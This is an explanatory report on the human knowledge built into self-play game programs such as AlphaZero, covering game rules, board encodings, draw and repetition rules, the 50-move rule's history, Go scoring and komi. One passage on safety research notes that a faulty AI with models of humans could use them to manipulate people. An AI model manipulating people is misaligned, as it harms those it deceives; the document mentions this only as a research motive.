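# Human knowledge embedded in game rules, state encodings and action spaces

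## Self-play systems and what they are given before training

A self-play system is a game-playing program that learns only from games it plays against itself. The best-known examples come from DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. Its Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, began by imitating the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used no human games at all. Within months, AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. A later system, MuZero, planned its moves without access to the rules. Before the first game, the builders of these programs still had to supply rules, a way to score a finished game, a numerical description of the board and of every possible move, a search procedure, and many settings. This report examines how much these things reveal about the people who made them.

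Self-play training has produced very strong players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself, and then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and later played it 100 times without losing.

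### The training loop

AlphaZero's central component is a neural network, a function whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a position, s, as input and produces two outputs. The policy, p, gives a probability for each move, and the value, v, estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Before training, the weights are random, so both outputs are useless.

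The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) before choosing a move, instead of playing directly from the policy. The search explores possible continuations from the current position. In AlphaZero's training, each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation follows one line of moves, favoring moves with a high policy probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When the line reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that evaluation in the averages for every move along the line. After the last simulation, the program counts how often the search tried each move from the current position and converts those counts into a second set of move probabilities, π.

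The search probabilities π usually favour much stronger moves than the policy's probabilities p, because the search looks ahead. Suppose the policy gives a high probability to a capture that loses a rook two half-moves later (a half-move is one move by one player). Simulations that follow the capture reach the loss, which lowers the capture's average value, so later simulations try other moves.

The program picks each move from π, playing both sides, until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each position, together with its search probabilities and the result, becomes a training example. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the policy closer to π and the value closer to z. The adjusted network improves the next searches, which then provide better targets. Silver and Barreto, in *Simulation-based search*,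 describe algorithms of this family as alternating between estimating how good the current way of playing is and using that estimate to play better.

When the network's weights are random, the search can rely only on the results of finished games. The rules score these games correctly however badly both sides played, and everything the network later learns about chess comes from those scores.

A single formula, the loss, measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. Training makes it as small as it can:

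l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result z and the predicted value v. If the network predicts 0.2, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 when the player wins and (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 when the player loses.

The second term compares the two sets of move probabilities. The notation πᵀ log p means the sum, over all moves, of each move's search probability times the logarithm of its policy probability, and the term is the negative of this sum. In a position with two legal moves and search probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the term is about 0.69 if the policy gives each move 0.5. If the policy also gives 0.9 and 0.1, the term falls to about 0.33, its minimum for that position.

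In the third term, θ is the network's weights and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The constant c, which the AlphaGo Zero team set to 0.0001, controls how strongly the term penalizes large weights. The penalty is meant to stop the network from fitting chance patterns in the games it trained on.

Human choices enter this formula indirectly, although none of its terms refers to humans. People wrote the rules that produce z and decided how to encode a board as the numbers that make up s. They also wrote the search that produces π, including the code that identifies legal moves, and chose the value of c.

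### "Tabula rasa" and the published lists

Both papers call this learning *tabula rasa*, Latin for a blank slate, and both qualify the phrase at once: the program has no knowledge of the game except its rules. Their technical appendices then spell out the exceptions item by item. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues list four:

1. the rules of Go, which the search uses to work out new positions, find legal moves and score finished games;
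2. Tromp-Taylor scoring, which follows a short formal statement of the rules and lets a program score any position without human agreement;
3. an input shaped like the board, a 19 × 19 grid;
4. the symmetries of Go, where rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the rules, and neither does swapping the colours, apart from komi (the points White receives to offset Black's first move).

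The AlphaZero list has five:

1. inputs and outputs arranged as feature planes, grids the size of the board that each hold one kind of fact about every square;
2. the rules of the game, for use in the search;
3. the rules again, for use in encoding positions and moves, for instance the right to castle or the way a pawn promotes;
4. the typical number of legal moves, which sets the scale of the random noise that makes the program explore;
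5. a maximum length for games, which the designers based on typical game length.

The later paper's list omits symmetry because chess lacks it. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling differs between the two sides of the board. The other changes partly reflect how the items were listed. AlphaGo Zero also used exploration noise and a 722-move length limit, but its list includes the limit under the first item and omits the noise. The number of items is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge the designers put in.

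The AlphaGo Zero paper states that its list of Go knowledge contains the items someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. This is a sensible test of whether an algorithm is general, but it leaves out anything that would carry over from one game to the next, including the tree search, the type of network (borrowed from image recognition) and the schedule of learning rates. The paper describes all three openly in the same appendix as the list.

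### Marcus's objection

The unlisted parts were what bothered Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. "Innate" means present before learning starts, whether genes or programmers put it there. A true blank slate would have r and k at zero and a at a bare minimum, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward, and would learn the rest from experience. Marcus adds that a can never reach zero. Any learner must generalise from its examples in some way, and the No Free Lunch theorem shows that no single way is best for every problem.

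AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are far from that minimum. Their tree search belongs under a, and also under r because it needs a tree to work on. They were also given the board layout, the rules and convolution, a network design that applies the same pattern detector at every point of the board, so that a shape learned in one corner is available in the others. Marcus also notes that most of the AlphaGo Zero paper's 17 authors knew Go well, and that one of them, Fan Hui, had been European champion. Even the decision to leave out the symmetry trick for chess took some knowledge of chess. On this accounting, self-play changes only e, from which it removes only the human examples.

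Marcus's best comparison is with an older DeepMind system that learned Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. It was given no rules, game-specific representation, symmetry trick or tree search, so it was closer to a blank slate than its successors. Marcus suspects, without direct evidence, that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go, failed, and did not report it. A more careful version of his argument is that the successors' extra structure probably accounts for part of their extra strength. He also predicted that DeepMind would be unlikely to do as well if it removed more of that structure. MuZero is evidence against this prediction as far as the rules are concerned, but it kept the tree search.

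Marcus asked how much built-in machinery an intelligent system needs. Whether that machinery contains information about people is a separate question. Convolution is a large piece of built-in structure, but any engineer, human or not, would have reason to invent it for grids with recurring patterns. The chess rule that a game is drawn after 50 moves without progress hardly counts as machinery, but it does contain information about people, since the number is 50 only because they settled on it.

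Defenders of the "tabula rasa" claim can answer Marcus from the papers themselves, which list the domain knowledge used. The list is short. Stockfish at the time relied on more built-in knowledge: values for each piece, terms for king safety and pawn structure, a library of openings, and rules for which lines to stop searching. Human experts had refined much of this over decades. AlphaGo Zero did not even use the standard ban on filling in one's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Marcus grants some of this. He calls the approach "reductive", meaning that one gets a system to work and then removes as much built-in machinery as possible, and he thought a 2017 talk by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was the best example of it he had seen.

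This answer is good for the network, whose weights started out random and whose training data contained no human games. It is weaker for the program as a whole, and DeepMind's public wording continued to blur the distinction between the network and the program. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AlphaZero*, a post for general readers, that the system had no built-in domain knowledge except the basic rules. That is a little too strong, since their own list includes the scaling of the noise and the maximum game length, neither of which is a rule of chess.

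More recent versions of the claim are mostly about data. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict agents that gain superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience", which allows for some human data. One of the systems they discuss, DeepMind's formal mathematics program AlphaProof, relies on such data. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes it as AlphaZero's algorithm joined to a pre-trained language model. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's description of the company, makes a stronger claim, promising a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience "without relying on human data". Richard Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, whose agents, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning,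 and How to Start It Again*, are to learn from their own experience "rather than from us".

Even the bold version leaves Marcus's other three variables unchanged. Kahn (2026) explains in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that in reinforcement learning, the kind of training Ineffable is committed to, a model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward set by the person training it. A system can therefore learn without human data and still depend on a human decision about what counts as success.

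### Kinds of content and kinds of reader

Some safety researchers care about this remaining human knowledge because they want to build capable AI without human models, meaning any representations inside the system that let it predict human behaviour, judgement or preferences. This is partly because such models would help a faulty system manipulate people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) expect an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. But they warn that even tasks with no apparent connection to people "leak at least a little information" about the motives behind them, and that even highly abstract puzzles contain information about their designers. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) also suggests that some leakage seems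 inevitable, because human artifacts show how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Board games are human artifacts too, however abstract they are. Neither piece measures how much information leaks or identifies who could notice it.

To get further it helps to sort what the designers supply, and what follows from it, into three kinds.

A *forced fact* is true of a game for any player once the rules are fixed. In chess, for example, a queen is worth more than a knight. People teach this to children, but it follows from how the pieces move, so a program can discover it alone. Silver and colleagues recount that, well before AlphaZero, programs estimated chess piece values through self-play, starting from random values. A network that rates queens above knights has therefore learned nothing about people beyond what the rules contain.

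A *convention* is a rule or number that people chose and could have chosen differently. One example is the 50-move limit in chess, which means 50 moves by each player, or 100 half-moves. The game would still work well with a limit of 40 or 60.

An *engineering setting* is a choice someone made to get training to work. For chess, the AlphaZero team set the parameter that shapes the exploration noise to 0.3. This value isn't part of chess, and another team might have chosen a different one.

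How much human knowledge the rules, state encoding and action space convey also depends on which of three recipients is considered. The first is the trained network, which retains only what training stores in its weights. The queen's higher value is stored there because it helps predict who wins.

The second is the *input reader*, an imaginary ideal reasoner who sees every input and reward that the network receives and can think about them for as long as necessary. One of AlphaZero's chess inputs counts the moves since the last capture or pawn move. An input reader would notice that games stop with a reward of 0 whenever this count reaches its limit, and could then ask why someone chose that limit. The network only has to play well as the count rises, which doesn't require answering that question.

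The third is the *code reader*, an equally ideal reasoner who also has the source code, where the 0.3 is written out. That number never appears among the inputs, but the noise affects which positions come up in training, so an input reader might be able to estimate it roughly. Source code also contains names. The network receives the right to castle as a plane filled with ones or zeros, but a code reader may find the word "castling" beside it, which would be a first hint that the people who made this game had castles.

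## The rules of the game

AlphaZero receives the rules of a game as a simulator, software that holds the starting position, lists the legal moves in any position and computes the position each move leads to. The simulator also determines when a game has ended and who has won.

Game description languages, which researchers designed so that one program could play many games, have to cover the same ground. One of them belongs to Ludii, software from Maastricht University for modelling the world's traditional games. Piette, Soemers and colleagues (2019), in *Ludii*, divide a game's rules into three components:

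- Start, a list of actions that set up the board;
- Play, a function that takes a position and returns the legal moves;
- End, a list of conditions that finish the game, each with a score for every player.

A successor function, T, applies a move a to a position s and returns the next position, so that T(s, a) = s′.

According to Silver and colleagues' list of the domain knowledge in AlphaZero, the tree search uses the rules to produce the position after each move, to check whether the game has ended, and to score it if it has. That score replaces the network's estimate. If a line ends with a queen move that gives checkmate, for example, the simulator moves the queen, finds that the opponent's king is under attack and that no legal reply exists, and returns a win. The search records the win even if the network would have valued the position at 0.

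AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every half-move in its chess training, so a game of 100 half-moves would take 80,000 simulations. Training ran to 44 million games, which would total about 3.5 trillion simulations if the games averaged that length. All the positions reached in these simulations follow from the rules, so they contain no information beyond what is in the rules, however much computing it takes to find them.

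### How long the rules are

*The game of Go*, by Tromp and Taylor, states the rules of Go in ten numbered items that total about 180 words. Each point of a 19 × 19 grid is black, white or empty. A point "reaches" a colour if a path of adjacent points, all of its own colour, connects it to a point of that colour. To move, a player colours an empty point, then captures (empties) every opposing point that doesn't reach an empty one. Scoring uses the same definition, since an empty point counts for Black if it reaches only black.

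At eight bits per character, this text takes about 7,500 bits. (A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely options.) A computer program can be shorter. For the blog post *Simplest Interesting Game* (2013), a programmer wrote programs that check moves and identify the winner in several games, then removed everything unnecessary and compressed them. The Go program came to 593 bytes, checkers to 646, dots and boxes to 499, and Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, to 377. A byte is eight bits, so the rules of Go fit into 593 × 8 = 4,744 bits.

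This number is an upper bound on the information in the rules. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest possible description of something its Kolmogorov complexity. If K_L(G) is the length of the shortest description of a game G in a language L, and d is any complete description of G in that language, then

K_L(G) ≤ length of d

The 593-byte program for Go works, so its length is an upper bound on the information in the rules. A shorter program, if someone finds one, would lower that bound. The bound also limits how much anyone could learn from the rules alone about the people who made them.

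The bound depends on the language. If L and M are two languages, then

K_L(G) ≤ K_M(G) + c

where c is the length of a program, written in L, that interprets descriptions written in M. The constant c is the same for every game. It hardly matters for an object that takes billions of bits to describe, but the interpreter for an ordinary programming language is far longer than the rules of Go. A few thousand bits are enough only for a reader who already has the interpreter.

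The length of a chess description depends heavily on the language it is written in. Piette, Soemers and colleagues report that chess takes 4,392 tokens (words, numbers and symbols) in GDL, an older language based on formal logic, 641 in Regular Boardgames and 548 in Ludii. *An Empirical Evaluation of Two General Game Systems* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) gives 186 for Ludii. The larger Ludii figure probably includes options for variants, which the Ludii team often puts in the same file.

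A GDL description has to define the board, and even arithmetic, from scratch. Ludii has built-in concepts such as "slide" and "step", so the chess file only has to name them. Ludii's defaults shorten descriptions further. According to *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (2022), a game has two players unless its description specifies a different number. The 24-token description of tic-tac-toe has no rule for a full board, because Ludii makes players pass when they have no move and declares a draw when everyone has passed.

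These shortcuts work because Ludii's designers studied the games people play. Their library contains boards, hands and decks of cards, under names most players would recognise. Much of the human knowledge in a Ludii game is therefore in the language, and someone reading the code would probably learn more about human games from the library than from the chess file.

The smallest chess programs give a rough size in bytes for the rules of chess. Toledo Gutiérrez's *Toledo Atomchess Game* presents a 326-byte program that plays the basic moves but leaves out castling, promotion and *en passant*, a special pawn capture. BootChess, at 487 bytes, leaves out castling, *en passant* and promotion to anything but a queen, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki it can move its own king into check. Dmitry Shechtman later announced a 288-byte program in the forum thread *BootChess (minimal chess engine)*,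 but said it wasn't full chess either.

A larger program by Toledo Gutiérrez, Atomchess Reloaded, has castling, *en passant* and promotion to a queen. It takes 779 bytes, or 6,232 bits. The program omits promotion to other pieces and the draw rules, so its size isn't strictly an upper bound for chess. But it also includes a move-choosing search, a screen display and a table of piece values, which aren't rules of chess, so a complete simulator of about the same size seems possible.

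Part of the difference between 326 bytes and 779 comes from checking the human opponent's moves and from extra years of work on the smaller program. Even so, the difference shows that the ordinary moves of all six kinds of piece fit into very little code, and that a handful of exceptions take up much of the rest. Silver and colleagues note that the rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board, whereas a chess pawn can move two squares only from its starting row and promotes only on the last. Many of the exceptions in chess were added to the game later.

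### How players changed chess

Chess probably began in India in the 6th century and reached Europe through Persia and the Muslim world. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, explain that medieval Europeans still played a game close to shatranj, the Persian form, in which two pieces were much weaker than they are now. The piece that became the queen moved one square diagonally. The piece that became the bishop jumped exactly two squares diagonally, so it could reach only eight of the board's 64 squares.

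Chess once had weaker pieces, so the armies needed many moves to come into contact and checkmate was hard to force. This may be why a player could also win by capturing everything except the opposing king. In the late 15th century, European players addressed both problems by giving the queen and bishop their modern moves. A queen in the middle of an empty board went from attacking four squares to attacking 27.

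The double pawn step, which medieval European players introduced before the new queen, also sped up the game. Two opposing pawns need four half-moves to meet in the centre if they advance one square at a time, but only two with the double step. The double step let a pawn pass an enemy pawn that would otherwise have had a chance to capture it. *En passant* restores that chance by letting the enemy pawn capture as if the first pawn had moved only one square.

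Castling made the king safer. In older chess the king had a special leap as its first move. Once queens and bishops could attack from across the board, a king in the centre was in more danger, and castling moved it towards a corner while bringing a rook into play. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later version of the study by Tomašev and colleagues, dates castling in its current form to the 17th century. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, points out that no other rule lets a player move two pieces at once.

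The motives given here are partly inferences from how each change affects play, but some of the reasoning for Go is on record. Taylor's arguments are about recruiting players and keeping them interested. He asks readers to take the Tromp-Taylor rules to their clubs and national associations, and argues that the Japanese way of ending a game puzzles beginners and drives some of them away. He counts four independent differences between Chinese and Japanese rules, which would allow 16 combinations. He slightly prefers to let players make moves that kill their own stones, since more options give more room for skill.

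### AlphaZero on altered rules

Testing a new rule used to require many people to play with it for years. Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero instead. They made nine small changes to chess, one at a time, and trained a new network from random weights for each, using the same settings. They then had each network play itself in 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 games at one minute per move. To keep the games from being nearly identical, the program chose the first 20 half-moves at random, favouring moves that its search had tried often.

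The table gives the share of draws and White's average score, which counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½. In classical chess at one second per move, White won 7.7% of games and drew 88.2%, so the score was 7.7 + 88.2/2 = 51.8%. A perfectly balanced game would give 50%.

| Variant | Change | Draws, 1 second | Draws, 1 minute | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
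| Classical | None | 88.2% | 97.9% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No-castling | No castling at all | 84.4% | 96.8% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first 10 moves | 90.0% | 98.5% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Pawn one square | No double pawn step | 88.9% | 98.8% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins | 86.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Torpedo | Double pawn step from any square | 71.9% | 89.4% | 56.8% | 54.0% |
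| Semi-torpedo | Double pawn step from the third row too | 81.0% | 96.4% | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can retreat one square | 91.6% | 99.0% | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can step sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces | 87.8% | 98.1% | 52.6% | 50.8% |

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Tomašev and colleagues used the game results to calculate the probability that each variant's true draw rate is lower than that of classical chess. At one minute per move, this probability is close to 1 for Torpedo, 0.95 for Semi-torpedo, 0.93 for No-castling and 0.87 for Stalemate=win. At one second per move, it is close to 1 for all four. The comparison assumes that the ten networks are about equally strong, which is plausible but hard to check because most of the variants have no outside opponents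 to test against.

Every variant was a workable game. White's advantage stayed modest, and the median game lasted between 62 and 76 moves, compared with 68 for classical chess. The new moves also mattered, since 99.6% of Pawn-sideways games played at one second per move included a sideways pawn move. Castling, the double step and the ban on retreating pawns are therefore conventions, and chess could have developed without any one of them and still been a deep game.

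The values of chess pieces also follow from rules that people chose. Tomašev and colleagues estimated these values by fitting a simple formula that predicts a game's result from the number of pieces each side has. A queen was worth 9.5 pawns in classical chess, but 7.1 in Torpedo and 5.9 in Pawn-sideways, two variants in which pawns are more mobile and therefore worth more.

The experiment shows less clearly what players want from a game. They presumably want balance, a good chance of a decisive result, and an end within one sitting. The first two conflict in these results, since the four variants with the fewest draws also give White the largest advantage. Players may also want variety. The researchers used each network's policy to estimate how many plausible ways the first 20 half-moves could go, and found about 2.6 trillion for classical chess and 1.3 trillion for Torpedo, but about 82,000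 trillion for the slow, drawish Pawn one square.

Classical chess is somewhere in the middle on all of these measures, which fits the idea that players settled on a compromise, but not the simpler idea that they kept whatever made games more decisive. Castling, for example, survived for centuries, although AlphaZero's games have fewer draws without it.

AlphaZero's draw rates are also a poor guide to human games. At a No-castling tournament in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games were decisive, compared with about 3% of AlphaZero's games at one minute per move. One tournament is a small sample, but a gap this wide suggests that the draw rate depends at least as much on who is playing as on the rules. The people who shaped chess made plenty of mistakes when they played, and they kept rules that produced good games between players like themselves. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that what is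 difficult for AlphaZero to calculate may also be difficult for humans, but say this would need testing in practice.

Under the 50-move rule, a pawn move normally counts as progress, because pawns can't go back. In the Pawn-back and Pawn-sideways variants, pawns can retreat or step sideways, so two players could shuffle them forever. The researchers therefore stopped counting those moves as progress, so that games would finish.

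The researchers looked for small changes that would preserve the symmetry and aesthetic appeal of chess, and enthusiasts had already proposed many of them, so the nine variants aren't a random sample of possible rules. The results show that good games exist close to chess, but not how rare good games are among all possible rule sets. If most random rule sets are dull, lopsided or endless, then people's decision to keep chess is evidence of their tastes. Finding out would require testing a much wider range of rules.

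### What remains in the simulator

A simulator encodes how pieces move but not what people call them. In the printed code of Toledo Atomchess, the pieces are the numbers 1 to 6, and a knight is 5. The program stores the board in rows of 16 cells, so moving one row up or down changes the cell number by 16. The knight's eight moves are ±14, ±18, ±31 and ±33. For example, 33 is two rows and one cell (2 × 16 + 1). The program uses letters for the pieces only in the screen display, and nothing in the code represents the knight as a horse.

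The names of chess pieces also changed separately from their moves. The bishop's predecessor was an elephant in India and Persia, and the queen's was a royal counsellor. Europeans renamed both pieces before they changed the moves. A simulator of the older game could use either set of names without affecting play. Likewise, the Ludii Portal lists China as the origin of Go, but a program can play Go without that information.

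Self-play systems also leave out social rules, which they don't need. These rules cover matters such as clocks, disturbances, unclear placements and unfair advice, and they exist because players have bodies, get impatient and sometimes cheat. Taylor sets them aside and describes the ten core rules as exactly what a computer needs to know.

Two simulators describe mathematically the same game if their positions and moves can be paired off so that turns, legal moves and results all match. In a well-known equivalent of tic-tac-toe, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. These rules don't mention a grid, but they preserve its pattern of lines. If the numbers are arranged in a 3 × 3 magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, each winning set is a line of three.

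Whatever survives this kind of disguise belongs to the game itself. In chess, that includes which squares each piece can reach from which others. It also includes the rules that players take turns and that one side's win is the other's loss, along with the results of centuries of adjustment. For example, a network trained on the bare simulator has to learn that a king and rook can move together once, and only if neither has moved before. Players settled on that rule in the 17th century out of concern for their kings' safety, but the code for it doesn't include this history.

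## Draws, scoring and limits on game length

The rules for moving pieces don't guarantee that a game will end. Two chess players with a king and a rook each could move them around indefinitely, and two Go players could keep recapturing single stones from each other in the same place. Someone has to decide when play stops and how to score the final position, and usually more than one choice would work. In self-play, these choices determine z, the game result that the network's value output is trained to predict, so they affect every training example.

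### Repeated positions

Under *Article 9* of the laws of chess published by FIDE, the international chess federation, a player can claim a draw when the same position appears for the third time. Two positions count as the same only if the same player is to move and the possible moves are identical, including castling and *en passant*. If neither player claims a draw, the game ends automatically when the position appears for the fifth time.

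AlphaZero has no way to claim a draw, so Silver and colleagues made the third appearance of a position an automatic draw. This removed a human decision from the game, but perfect players would get the same results under either rule, because a player who would lose by playing on would claim the draw. The player about to repeat the position can claim it before moving, and the opponent can claim it afterwards.

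Chess's threefold repetition rule could require only two appearances of a position without changing the result of perfect play from the starting position. A player who can force checkmate can do so by getting closer to mate with every move, without ever repeating a position. The extra appearance is useful to people, who sometimes repeat a position by accident or to gain time on the clock.

Games differ in how they treat repeated positions. A chess player who is losing can often force a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opponent can't avoid. In shogi, the player giving those checks loses, and other repetitions lead to a draw only at the fourth appearance. The Tromp-Taylor rules of Go forbid any move that recreates an earlier board position. A network trained on chess learns that perpetual check saves lost games, but this is true only because of how chess players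 chose to treat repetition.

### The 50-move rule

Chess has so many possible positions that players could go thousands of moves without repeating one. The 50-move rule therefore lets a player claim a draw if neither side has captured anything or moved a pawn in the last 50 moves. This stops a player with no real chance of winning from playing on indefinitely to tire the opponent out.

People have disagreed about the move limit for centuries. Shatranj had a limit of 70 moves. The Spanish player Ruy López introduced the limit of 50 in a book of 1561. Pietro Carrera, an Italian writer of the next generation, thought 24 was right, and the 19th-century French master La Bourdonnais argued for 60. The rule's scope and method of counting changed too. In 1800 it covered only certain endgames, and the count began when a player asked for it.

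Players once believed that 50 moves were enough to win any winnable endgame. In the early 20th century, analysts found exceptions, including some positions with two knights against a pawn and others with a rook and bishop against a rook. FIDE spent the next several decades trying to accommodate them:

| Year | Limit for the exceptional endgames |
|---|---|
| 1928 | Twice the number of moves that theory required |
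| 1952 | 100 moves, if the players agreed to it before the game |
| 1984 | 100 moves, for endgames listed in the rule |
| 1989 | 75 moves, for six listed endgames |
| 1992 | 50 moves, with no exceptions |

The 1928 rule allowed 132 moves for rook and bishop against rook, because analysts thought the hardest positions took 66, half that number. The true maximum is 59. Finding these maximums reliably required computers that could work backwards from finished positions and cover every possible arrangement of a few pieces. In the 1980s, Ken Thompson used the chess computer Belle to find many more endgames that take over 50 moves to win. The winning moves often looked random to human experts, and the positions rarely came up in real games.

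Each discovery made the list of exceptions look less complete, and FIDE eventually dropped it. By 2008, the record was a position in which the stronger side needs 517 moves to force a decisive capture or exchange. FIDE's present rule turns this win into a draw, as a compromise between the true result of a position and the time players and organisers are willing to spend on it.

In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, a player can claim a win when seven or fewer pieces remain by citing a computer database that ignores the 50-move limit. Some positions that are draws over the board are therefore wins in correspondence chess.

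### How the limit changes a position's value

Let n be the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. Let d be the number of further half-moves that the stronger side needs to force checkmate, or to force a capture or pawn move that keeps the win. Without a limit, the position is worth +1 to the stronger side. With a limit of 50 moves, or 100 half-moves, its value under perfect play is

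v = +1 if n + d ≤ 100, and 0 otherwise.

In the hardest positions with a rook and bishop against a rook, the stronger side makes 59 moves and the opponent makes 58 in between, so d = 117 half-moves. These positions are draws under the 50-move rule, even if the count has just restarted. They were wins under the 75-move limit of 1989, which allowed 150 half-moves.

The rule also affects positions that take fewer than 50 moves to win. Suppose a win takes 40 moves, so d = 79. The position is worth +1 if n is 21 or less and 0 if n is 22 or more, even though the pieces are on the same squares. AlphaZero can tell these cases apart because its inputs include a count of moves without progress.

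AlphaZero's training treats the 50-move limit as an automatic draw, so games that reach it have z = 0, and the network learns to value such positions accordingly. Those values are correct under this limit but wrong for correspondence chess. The effect on most positions is probably small, since the basic checkmates take far fewer than 50 moves, but the limit can also affect how the network values earlier positions. For example, if a rook and bishop can't beat a rook in time, a player who is ahead has less reason to make the exchanges that lead to that endgame.

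As with repetition, making the draw automatic can change the result of a game between people, though it wouldn't matter to perfect players. In the 2001 Armenian Championship, Gevorg Haroutjunian could have claimed a draw against Smbat Lputian after White's 136th move. Haroutjunian played on, made a mistake, and resigned on move 142. AlphaZero's simulator would have stopped that game and recorded a draw.

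The value of a draw is also a convention. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, put a draw halfway between a loss and a win, which matches the usual tournament practice of giving each player half a point. Suppose a player can either take a certain draw or try an attack that wins with probability p and otherwise loses. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the attack has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it is better than the draw only if p is more than ½. Some tournaments give three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss. The attack then has an expected score of 3p, so it is better whenever p is more than ⅓. A program trained on that scoring would probably take more risks.

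### Counting a finished game of Go

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Under Chinese rules, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. Under Japanese rules, it is the surrounded points plus the stones they have captured. Under both, the players first remove "dead" stones, which the opponent could capture no matter how their owner played. If the players disagree about which stones are dead, they play on until the position is clear or ask a referee.

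This agreement depends on both players understanding the position, and a new self-play program moves at random. Silver and colleagues explain that scores under human rules are "not well-defined" when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. AlphaGo Zero's training and search therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which counts every stone still on the board as alive. The team scored tournament and evaluation games under Chinese rules.

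The difference shows up in this position on a 5 × 5 board, where X is a black stone, O is a white stone and a dot is an empty point:

```
5   .  X  O  .  X
4   .  X  O  .  .
3   X  X  O  O  O
2   .  X  O  .  .
1   .  X  O  .  X
    A  B  C  D  E
```

The black stones at E1 and E5 are dead. White can surround and capture either of them, and neither has room to form a living group. Suppose both players pass here.

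- Under Chinese rules, the players remove the two dead stones. Black has 6 stones and 4 surrounded points, for a total of 10. White has 7 stones and 8 surrounded points, for a total of 15. White wins by 5 before komi.
- Under Japanese rules, Black has 4 surrounded points. White has 8, plus 2 for the dead stones, so White wins by 6.
- Under Tromp-Taylor rules, nobody removes anything. Black has 8 stones and 4 surrounded points, for a total of 12. The six empty points on the right reach both colours and count for neither side, so White has only 7 stones. Black wins by 5.

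White could have avoided this by capturing the two stones before passing, which takes four moves. If Black passes each time, the Tromp-Taylor score becomes 15–10 to White, the same as the Chinese score. The four moves don't change White's score under Chinese rules, because each new stone counts the same as the surrounded point it fills. Under Japanese rules they would lower White's score by four points. People agree on which stones are dead so that they can skip these moves, which are tedious even when they don't affect the score.

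A program trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring has to learn to capture dead stones whenever the result depends on them. Once it does, switching to Chinese scoring rarely changes who wins. This is probably why AlphaGo Zero could compete under Chinese scoring after training with Tromp-Taylor.

### Komi

Japanese Go professionals traditionally played without komi, the points White receives as compensation for moving second. Tournaments introduced a few points of komi in the 20th century, and organisers raised it as Black kept winning more than half the games. Japan moved from 4.5 points to 5.5 and then 6.5, and China settled on 7.5, which was also the komi in AlphaGo Zero's games.

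Black's score on the board is always a whole number, so the half point in komi, the points White receives for moving second, prevents ties. With no ties to account for, AlphaGo Zero estimated only the probability of winning. Silver and colleagues suggest that having just two outcomes may make Go easier for a neural network to learn.

The choice of komi can decide who wins a game. Silver and colleagues describe a self-play game from 70 hours into AlphaGo Zero's training, which White won by half a point. Komi was 7.5, so Black was 7 points ahead on the board. With a komi of 6.5, the same moves would have given Black the win and reversed the training target for every position in the game.

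A change of one point in komi doesn't always matter, though. A 19 × 19 board has 361 points. If every point belongs to one side or the other, Black's lead under Chinese counting is 361 minus twice White's score, which is always an odd number. Black therefore needs a lead of at least 7 to win with a komi of either 5.5 or 6.5. Raising komi from 6.5 to 7.5 makes the minimum lead 9, so games in which Black leads by exactly 7 become wins for White.

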